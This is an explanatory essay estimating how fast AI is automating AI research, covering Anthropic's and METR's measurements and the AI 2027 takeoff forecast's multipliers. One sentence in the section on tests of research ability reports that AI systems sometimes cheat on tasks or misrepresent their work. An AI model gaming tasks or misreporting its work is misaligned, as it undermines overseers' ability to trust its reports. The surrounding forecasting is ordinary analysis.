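# How Fast Will AI Automate AI Research, and What Would the Speed-Up Do to Security and Competition?

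## What does it mean to say that AI speeds up AI research?

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, which includes inventing better training methods, collecting and cleaning data, writing the software that trains a model and testing the result. AI companies increasingly use their own systems to help with this work. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this change into stages. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. Chatbots then supplied short snippets, which people copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own, wrote and edited whole files. Today's agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In a last stage, for which Anthropic gives no date, agents would build and train new models.

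Each improved AI system can help build the next one, so AI progress might accelerate, and forecasters try to estimate by how much. Their figures are easy to misread because "ten times faster" may refer to writing code, all of researchers' labour, improving AI software, or AI progress as a whole. The differences between these are large. On fairly ordinary assumptions, tenfold faster coding makes AI progress as a whole only 14% to 21% faster.

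### The steps of AI research

Most AI research proceeds by experiment. Suppose a team suspects that training a model on a different mix of textbooks and web pages would make it good at mathematics using less computation. Someone must decide to test this idea ahead of a dozen others. Someone then writes the code to prepare the current and new mixes and train a small model on each. The chips run for hours or days. Finally, someone decides whether the difference in results is real, whether it would hold in a much larger model, and what to try next.

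*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might develop, groups these steps into two activities. Experiment selection covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results; skill at it is called research taste. Experiment implementation covers coding, running and monitoring the experiments. In the typical month the paper describes, one large training run takes up most of a company's chips. Several teams share the rest, and each does perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at one scale move up to the next, and a few end up in the large run.

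AI does not help equally with all of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect implementation to be automated first, because example code is plentiful and a program is easier to check than a research judgement. Chip time is a different kind of obstacle, since faster programming does not shorten a training run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the longest runs can take three months or more.

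### Compute and software

AI progress comes from two broad sources, compute and software. Compute is the quantity and quality of the chips that train and run the models. Chan and colleagues define software broadly to include data, algorithms, code and research processes. Most forecasts of a speed-up focus on software because its feedback is quicker. A company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

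Researchers compare the two sources using a common unit called effective compute. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the training compute, a model trained with it counts as having had three times the compute. The two kinds of gain multiply, so a company that quadruples its training compute and triples its software efficiency in a year has twelve times the effective compute.

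How much of the growth comes from software depends on which estimate of efficiency one accepts, and the estimates differ widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That figure covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes the later stages and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall per year between 2023 and 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and tests on a single scale, also reports faster gains than earlier work, though its results are broadly consistent with that work.

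Gains from compute and software multiply, so it is natural to divide the credit between them by counting doublings. If compute quadruples each year, to use a round figure, it doubles twice. A threefold software gain is about 1.6 doublings, or 44% of the total. A 16-fold gain raises the software share to 67%, and a 60-fold gain raises it to 75%. The high figures need some caution because they measure how efficiently developers can reach a level of performance that somebody has already reached, which may well be easier than advancing the frontier.

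The word "software" also covers very different things, including training data and training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold over the period, and better recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their training runs used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model takes, so the proportions may differ at the frontier.

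Gains from software are also hard to separate from gains from compute, because some methods improve efficiency substantially only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and 4-fold in one 100,000 times larger. A company that adopted it while scaling up would record a large software gain, much of which it would not have seen with its old chips. Davidson guesses that the distortion is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

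### Four speed-ups

Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers at an AI company complete coding work with AI than without it. It covers only coding, which is one step of research.

The multiplier on research labour is a wider measure, the factor by which AI help raises the useful work of the whole research staff. A multiplier of two is equivalent to doubling the staff with people of the same quality. It covers choosing and interpreting experiments as well as coding, but not chips.

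The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the leading company, one that uses AI in its research and one that cannot use AI from after 2024. Neither can significantly increase its compute. If the second company needs five weeks to make the progress the first makes in one, the multiplier is 5.

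The last kind of speed-up is in AI progress overall, including the contribution from training compute, which continues to grow as usual. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was describing overall progress, whatever the causes.

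### From coding to research labour

Amdahl's law governs the first conversion. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it holds for any job made of steps. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

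Suppose coding fills 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes 4% of the original time and the other work still takes 60%, so the whole job takes 64% as long and research goes 1.56 times as fast. Even infinitely fast coding would raise that only to 1.67, because the other 60% would remain. Speeding up the other work would help much more. If AI doubled the speed of that work while coding stayed ten times faster, research would go 2.9 times as fast.

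The 40% is only an illustration, and Amdahl's law assumes that people go on organising the rest of their work as before, which they may not. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, in what they call a guess, that coding about 100 times faster would make software progress 5 times faster. Applied strictly, the law would give that result only if coding took up about 81% of the time. They reach 5 by supposing instead that abundant coding labour changes how a company uses its chips. The company can debug experiments before running them, stop bad ones early, and give all its chips for a while to the most urgent project, because the code for the next experiment is ready as soon as the last one ends. Whether these savings are as large as they suppose is a matter of judgement.

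### From labour to software progress

More research labour does not bring proportionally more software progress, because ideas need chips to test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With research compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the software progress. Ten times the progress would take about 66 times the labour. The exponents are estimates, and the results also depend on the form of the equation, which assumes that extra labour always helps, though less and less. A company that had run out of chips for experiments would instead hit a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law.

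### From software progress to AI progress overall

The last conversion works differently, because software and compute do not wait for each other as the steps of a job do. Their contributions add up. If *w* is the share of progress that came from software before AI began to help, and *m* is the progress multiplier, then

overall speed-up = *w* × *m* + (1 − *w*).

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that training compute supplied about half of AI progress and software the other half. On that assumption, doubling the pace of software progress makes AI progress 1.5 times faster. For example, if compute and software efficiency each grow fourfold a year, effective compute, which is their product, grows 16-fold. If software then improves twice as fast, its efficiency grows 16-fold a year and effective compute grows 64-fold, which would have taken a year and a half at the old pace. If software's share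 were three-quarters, the same doubling would make AI progress 1.75 times faster.

The following figures combine the three conversions. They are based on the formula in Tadepalli, with coding at 40% of researchers' time and research compute held fixed.

| What becomes 10 times faster | Research labour | Software progress | AI progress overall, software share one-half | AI progress overall, software share three-quarters |
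|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.56× | 1.28× | 1.14× | 1.21× |
| Research labour | 10× | 3.5× | 2.3× | 2.9× |
| Software progress | 66× (required) | 10× | 5.5× | 7.75× |

For overall AI progress to be ten times faster, the progress multiplier would have to be 19 at the lower share and 13 at the higher share.

There is now some reason to prefer the higher share. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of how well its models predict text. It is part of a debate about whether laboratories should use that measure to limit themselves. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most Claude models released in 2026,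 including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run. For such a developer, the software share would approach one, and doubling software progress would nearly double AI progress.

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* is more specific than "dominated". It attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms, counting extra spending on data separately. Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would then speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.6 or 1.8. Any recently observed share also needs correcting before it goes into the formula, because AI was already helping. If software supplied half of progress at first and AI then doubled the pace of software progress, software would supply two-thirds of the new total. Putting two-thirds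 into the formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.67, when the true figure was 1.5.

Despite this finding, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude models predicted text almost equally well before reinforcement learning but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities after it. Some of that gain came from better methods and some, presumably, from more chip time. So a high software share increases the effect of a given progress multiplier, but it does not make a high multiplier easier to reach, because research compute limits the multiplier at the earlier step.

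### Why the size matters

Progress multipliers of 1.5, 5 and 25 correspond, at a software share of three-quarters, to AI progress about 1.4, 4 and 19 times as fast as without AI help. A year's worth of progress at the unaided pace would then take nearly nine months, three months or nineteen days. Much of what protects a society from its own technology would still take as long as it does now. If a hospital needs a month to install a security patch, attackers' AI might improve in that month by six weeks' worth of unaided progress at the slowest of these speeds, or a year and a half's worth at the fastest. Chan and colleagues expect very fast progress to outrun normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their measures in advance. Faster progress would also make a given lag between rivals more significant. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese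 developers six to seven months behind American ones. If that lag stayed the same while the leaders went 19 times faster, it would represent about a decade of progress at the unaided pace.

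## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

A lag of six or seven months equals a decade of unaided progress only if AI progresses about 19 times as fast as it would without AI's help, and nobody has measured anything close to that. At Anthropic, the company we know most about, this progress multiplier was probably about 2 in October 2026, though anything from 1.3 to 3 is plausible. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, because no company runs a second version of itself without AI. Researchers infer it from records of what AI does inside the companies, from surveys and trials of the people who use it, and from how quickly new models improve. Their figures range from 1.04 to 12, largely because the researchers measure different things.

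### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By Anthropic's count, the number of lines merged per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure measures who writes the code, which doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. An engineer who dictated every line to a slow assistant would reach 100% without saving any time. The eightfold rise comes closer to measuring how much AI speeds up coding, but Anthropic says it is almost certainly an overstatement, since it counts lines regardless of their value. Some of the new code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut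 one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But presumably nobody would have spent four years on it, so Anthropic gained a more reliable system, which is worth much less to its research than four years of an engineer's time.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still thinks the code count is informative. Kwa (2026) found that every standard economic model he tried gave a multiplier on research labour above 2, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. A simple version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on his assumption. Suppose coding once took 40% of researchers' time, and that research output depends on coding and other work as software progress depends on labour and compute in Greenblatt's formula. Eight times the code then gives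 8^0.4, or 2.3 times the output. If a line is worth only half what it was before 2025, the result falls to 1.7.

Anthropic's Favaro and Wright reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that the share of research and development work AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, figures that Chan and colleagues cite. If the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed, and this work now takes almost none of their time, then by Amdahl's law that alone would make research labour 1.35 times as productive. The true effect should be larger, because AI also assists with much of the other 74%. The estimate is uncertain, though, because a share of tasks is not necessarily a share of time.

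Most of the figures OpenAI has published measure how much its researchers use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. These figures all measure inputs to research. An hour of agent time may produce much more than an hour of human work, or nothing useful, so the figures do not mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its staff.

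OpenAI also looked at results, which were more mixed. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, which would allow more experiments in any case. Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures.

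### Surveys of staff and trials of developers

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much, up from 1.25 times in staff surveys some seven months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in METR's autumn assessment of the company, staff who used the best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

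Forecasters often use these answers as estimates of coding uplift. But the March question covered a person's whole output, so its answers are closer to estimates of the multiplier on research labour.

There are good reasons to discount the reported level. The 12 comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, included in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that it provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the survey's small sample and its coarse questions and their framing. People also struggle to estimate how long a task would have taken without a tool they now use all day. Anthropic itself expects the true figure for March was somewhat below four. The rise is harder to dismiss, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would inflate every survey alike. Still, the wording changed between polls,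 and staff may have become more enthusiastic as the models improved.

Even an honest report of speed can overstate how much more value people produce. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed of their work and its value to them, their team or their leadership. They reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A researcher who used to make two charts in a morning and now makes six is three times as fast, but the work has not tripled in value if the four extra charts were not worth making before. METR considers value closer to what matters for research, though it is harder for people to estimate.

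A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. METR began its second in August 2025, with ten developers from its first study and 47 new ones, all from open-source projects. The developers listed their tasks in advance and received $50 an hour (METR, 2026). METR allowed AI on only some of the tasks, compared the times, and found a coding uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2.

METR believes this is too low, because the developers who gained most from AI tended to stay out of the trial or hold back the tasks where AI helped. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI does nothing for five of them but cuts the others to 20 minutes each. AI makes the developer 1.5 times as fast across all ten. But if the developer leaves out the five tasks that AI shortens, to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the trial finds no speed-up. Developers now also run several agents at once,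 which makes it unclear how long any one task took. METR (2026) gives this as another reason for changing its method. The trial is somewhat out of date, since it started before Anthropic had Mythos Preview. Its participants also were not engineers at an AI company with access to unreleased models.

In 2026, Ryan Greenblatt privately shared with forecasters an estimate of 1.7 for the multiplier on research labour, which falls between the trial and the surveys. This is one well-informed person's judgement, but it covers research as a whole, unlike a timed coding task or a count of merged lines.

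### Tests of research ability

How much further AI could speed up research depends on whether it can do the thinking as well as the coding. It does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not translate into faster training of real models.

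Anthropic also asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The stronger model performs worse without good supervision than when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this performance gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

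Research taste is harder to test, because someone must decide which choice was better. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The models seldom improved on good decisions, though. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

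P-Zero Research has compared models with people more directly, on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. In response, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Chan and colleagues also cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, though only in some situations.

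Whole projects are a harder test than single choices. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But they report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Getting a paper into a workshop is also much easier than improving a leading model. METR concluded in November that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a summary by one of Anthropic's founders in ETV Bharat.

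A model could choose experiments better than an expert and still make few important advances, because choosing well and having new ideas are different skills. For example, if a list of 100 possible changes to a training recipe includes one that works very well, an expert might find it after 20 experiments and a model with better judgement after 10. But if the best change is not on the list, better judgement only helps the model find the best listed change sooner. A model may also stop too early if it counts a small gain as a success, and so miss a larger one.

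How much this weakness slows research depends on how much progress relies on new ideas. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without inventing much. But smaller advances also need ideas, such as the better training methods that research teams routinely look for. If AI cannot yet make the most important contributions alone, people still have to supply much of what drives software progress.

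### How fast the models are improving

The other way to estimate the speed-up is to check whether new models are improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside the company. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

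The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. These figures measure overall AI progress, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

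The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and only 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic understated its earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

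The index also covers only certain kinds of work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. An earlier study by the research group Epoch AI gives some support to that warning. It found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but none on a fourth, in which models had five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

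Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In Epoch AI's data, it sped up when reasoning models arrived. These models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were largely a human invention. They probably do not explain METR's result, because the first ones appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, but another advance could have had a similar effect. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. For October 2026, it guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Interviewees told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting researchers and less through its own projects.

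Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat carried. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

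Anthropic's public risk report in August was more cautious than the private version. It said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

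### Today's progress multiplier

METR's figures can be used to estimate the progress multiplier. If Anthropic now progresses at twice its old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would progress at 1.2 times the old rate. AI therefore makes overall progress about 1.67 times as fast (2/1.2). The progress multiplier must be higher, because it measures only software progress, which is the only part AI speeds up. It is 1.9 if software supplies three-quarters of unaided progress and 2.3 if software supplies half.

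The estimates of research labour lead to a progress multiplier from the other direction, through Greenblatt's formula with research compute held fixed.

| Evidence | Research labour | Progress multiplier | AI progress overall, software share three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's private estimate, 2026 | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Kwa's minimum from code volume, second quarter of 2026 | 2× | 1.5× | 1.3× |
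| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | 4× | 2.1× | 1.9× |
| Anthropic staff reports, autumn 2026 | 12× | 3.9× | 3.2× |
| METR's central estimate, October 2026 | 3.2× to 4.7× (implied) | 1.9× to 2.3× | 1.7× |

The latest staff reports do not fit well with the other estimates. If people at Anthropic were 12 times as productive, overall progress should be more than three times as fast as without AI, but METR found that it was only twice as fast. Either staff overestimate their productivity by a factor of about three, or extra labour speeds up progress less than the formula assumes because chips for experiments have run short. Greenblatt's low estimate of 1.7 is probably out of date because the models improved so much during the year. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

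Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much a gain in labour productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40x if staff were right that they were 4x more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the 4x figure but argues that 40 times the labour would far more than double the pace. Its own guess is that about 5 times the labour would be enough, and it puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's timelines model at about 8. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5 if the software share is three-quarters and about 7 if it is one-half, so different assumptions about that share could explain most of the gap between 5 and 8. For Anthropic's 40x to be right, compute or tasks that AI cannot yet do would have to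 limit progress much more tightly.

Applying the same conversion to METR's full range of 1.3 to 3 gives progress multipliers from 1.3 to 3.3. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the central figure would fall to between 1.4 and 1.7. A range of 1.3 to 3, with a best guess of about 2, therefore seems reasonable for Anthropic, but it may not hold for other companies. No outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google, and METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together suggests that the average may be lower.

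Better data could narrow this range fairly quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recently co-written by researchers at METR, describes the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop, and lists data that laboratories could release. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, which would help show how far labour can substitute for compute.

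Neither would fully separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. To do that, a company could give a new internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the rest, and compare how much each group improved training efficiency in that month. Because the company would choose the teams, the developers who gain most from AI could not opt out as they did in METR's trial. Measuring efficiency gains instead of merged lines would also come much closer to measuring the progress multiplier. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing.

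## How did the AI 2027 scenario arrive at its speed-up figures?

The four progress multipliers in the AI 2027 scenario are 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, and Anthropic's multiplier of about 2 is still well below the lowest of them. The scenario's figures come from the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with it in April 2025. Takeoff here means the period between the automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence. The forecast's arithmetic is simple, and its inputs come mostly from the authors' own judgement and partly from a few very small surveys.

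In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has a superintelligent AI by the end of the year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team worked on the takeoff forecast fairly late, when changing the pace of the story would have taken a lot of effort. The forecast had some influence on the time between milestones, but mostly it explained what the team already thought.

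### The four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the company gets no more training compute afterwards. They then estimate how long it would take to reach three further milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Years people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
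| Superhuman coder | The coding part of AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 | 19 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than the best human researcher | 250 | 95 | 0.16 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

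To reach any of the first three milestones, the company must also be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best researcher.

"Far better" also has a specific meaning. The definition requires a superintelligent AI researcher to outperform a company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher is worth three median ones, the AI would be worth nine of the best, even before counting its speed. Artificial superintelligence has to meet a similar standard in every field, measured against the whole profession.

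The median forecast puts superintelligence in April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. That interval omits an important source of uncertainty, because the simulation varies the years people would need but treats the four multipliers as exact.

### From years of human work to months

For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the company's researchers would take to cross it with the same chips but without the new AI. They then divide this time by a multiplier that rises as the company crosses the gap.

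Take the first gap, with a human-only time of four years. The multiplier is 5 at the start and 25 at the end, and it rises geometrically, growing about 1.5-fold with each human-only year of progress. The first year's worth of progress takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18. That makes 145 days, or about 0.4 years. In general, if people alone would need *H* years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*,

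time with AI help = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

The published simulation gives 0.3 years for the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher. Most of the difference from the formula's result comes from the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years. For the other two gaps, the formula matches the published figures of 0.3 and 0.16 years.

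Halving both multipliers, to 2.5 and 12.5, would double the time, so the first gap would take 0.8 years instead of 0.4. The lower multiplier matters more because the company spends most of its time near it. Halving only the 5 would raise the time to 0.63 years, while halving only the 25 would raise it to 0.52.

The forecast fits about 118 years of human work into roughly one year. Each gap is about five times as large as the one before, but the average multiplier grows faster, from about 10 in the first gap to 64 in the second and nearly 600 in the third, so the later steps take no longer than the first. If the average multiplier grew less than fivefold from one gap to the next, each step would take longer than the last.

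### The human-only years

According to AXRP, Lifland considers these estimates the method's biggest weakness because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Nobody has experience improving a superhuman coder by hand.

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might lack. They gave a 25% chance that it would need only new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the new training would also require much more compute, so people would first have to make training more efficient. They gave another 30% chance that the gap would be a scientific problem needing new methods. They guessed that each of the last two cases would take about five years, citing game-playing AI, which overcame many similar barriers within a decade.

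Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years for the second gap from the size of the first. They assume that it takes ten years of research, at the 2025 rate, to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to build a superhuman one. Those five years raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The second gap is twice as large by definition, so they multiply the total by 1.5 twice more, which raises it by 19 years, to about 34.

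This result depends heavily on the five-year figure. If the superhuman researcher took ten years more than the median one, the same calculation would give 60 years for the next gap, and crossing it with AI help would take eleven months instead of less than four. For the last gap, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The authors think the upper end is probably too high, but the median of 95 years tells us little when the range is that wide.

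### Where the 5 comes from

The multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder depends on how far abundant coding can make up for scarce chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed five effects.

| Effect of having superhuman coders | Factor |
|---|---|
| The company can concentrate its chips on the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams find ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Teams waste less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 |
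| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Copies of one AI share the same blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |
| Combined | 5.8 (3.4 to 10) |

The first effect is the largest. If the best team has 20% of the chips, giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If code could be written instantly, having all the chips could make the team about five times as fast.

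The combined range of 3.4 to 10 assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent, which may well not be true. The first four estimates all assume that more coding can save compute, so if it saves less than expected, all four are probably too high. Multiplying the five low ends together gives 1.9, and multiplying the five high ends gives 18.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the result down to 5 and called it just a guess. They noted that the coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments, which is a reason for a higher figure. But they also noted that extending the same method to the next milestone gave an implausibly high result.

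### Where the 25 comes from

That extension was the first of three methods they tried for estimating the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher. It added several effects, such as a factor of 2 to 8 for the extra thought so many researchers could put into each decision. The resulting speed-up was 417-fold, which they set aside because it felt too high.

This was sensible, but it casts some doubt on the 5, which came from the same kind of list. People seem to overshoot when they estimate many separate gains and multiply them. In an earlier survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland cite, five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave separate factors that multiplied to about 14. When asked directly for the total, the same people said about 5. If the 5.8 is inflated in the same proportion, the true multiplier for a superhuman coder would be about 2.

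The second method starts by imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. With the same chips, each person then has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of their own working time. In an informal Slack poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would work 60% as fast with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because frontier research depends more on compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (Their extrapolation should in fact give 26%, or nearly 8, but that is a small error compared with the other uncertainties.)

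AI 2027 then multiplied the 7 by 3 to account for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 to account for every worker being as good as the best. It cut the result by about half because the copies would think alike, which left 26. Most of these steps could easily have used different numbers. Using the poll's 60% unadjusted would have given a final figure of about 50, and using the most pessimistic respondent's answer, 20%, would have given about 10.

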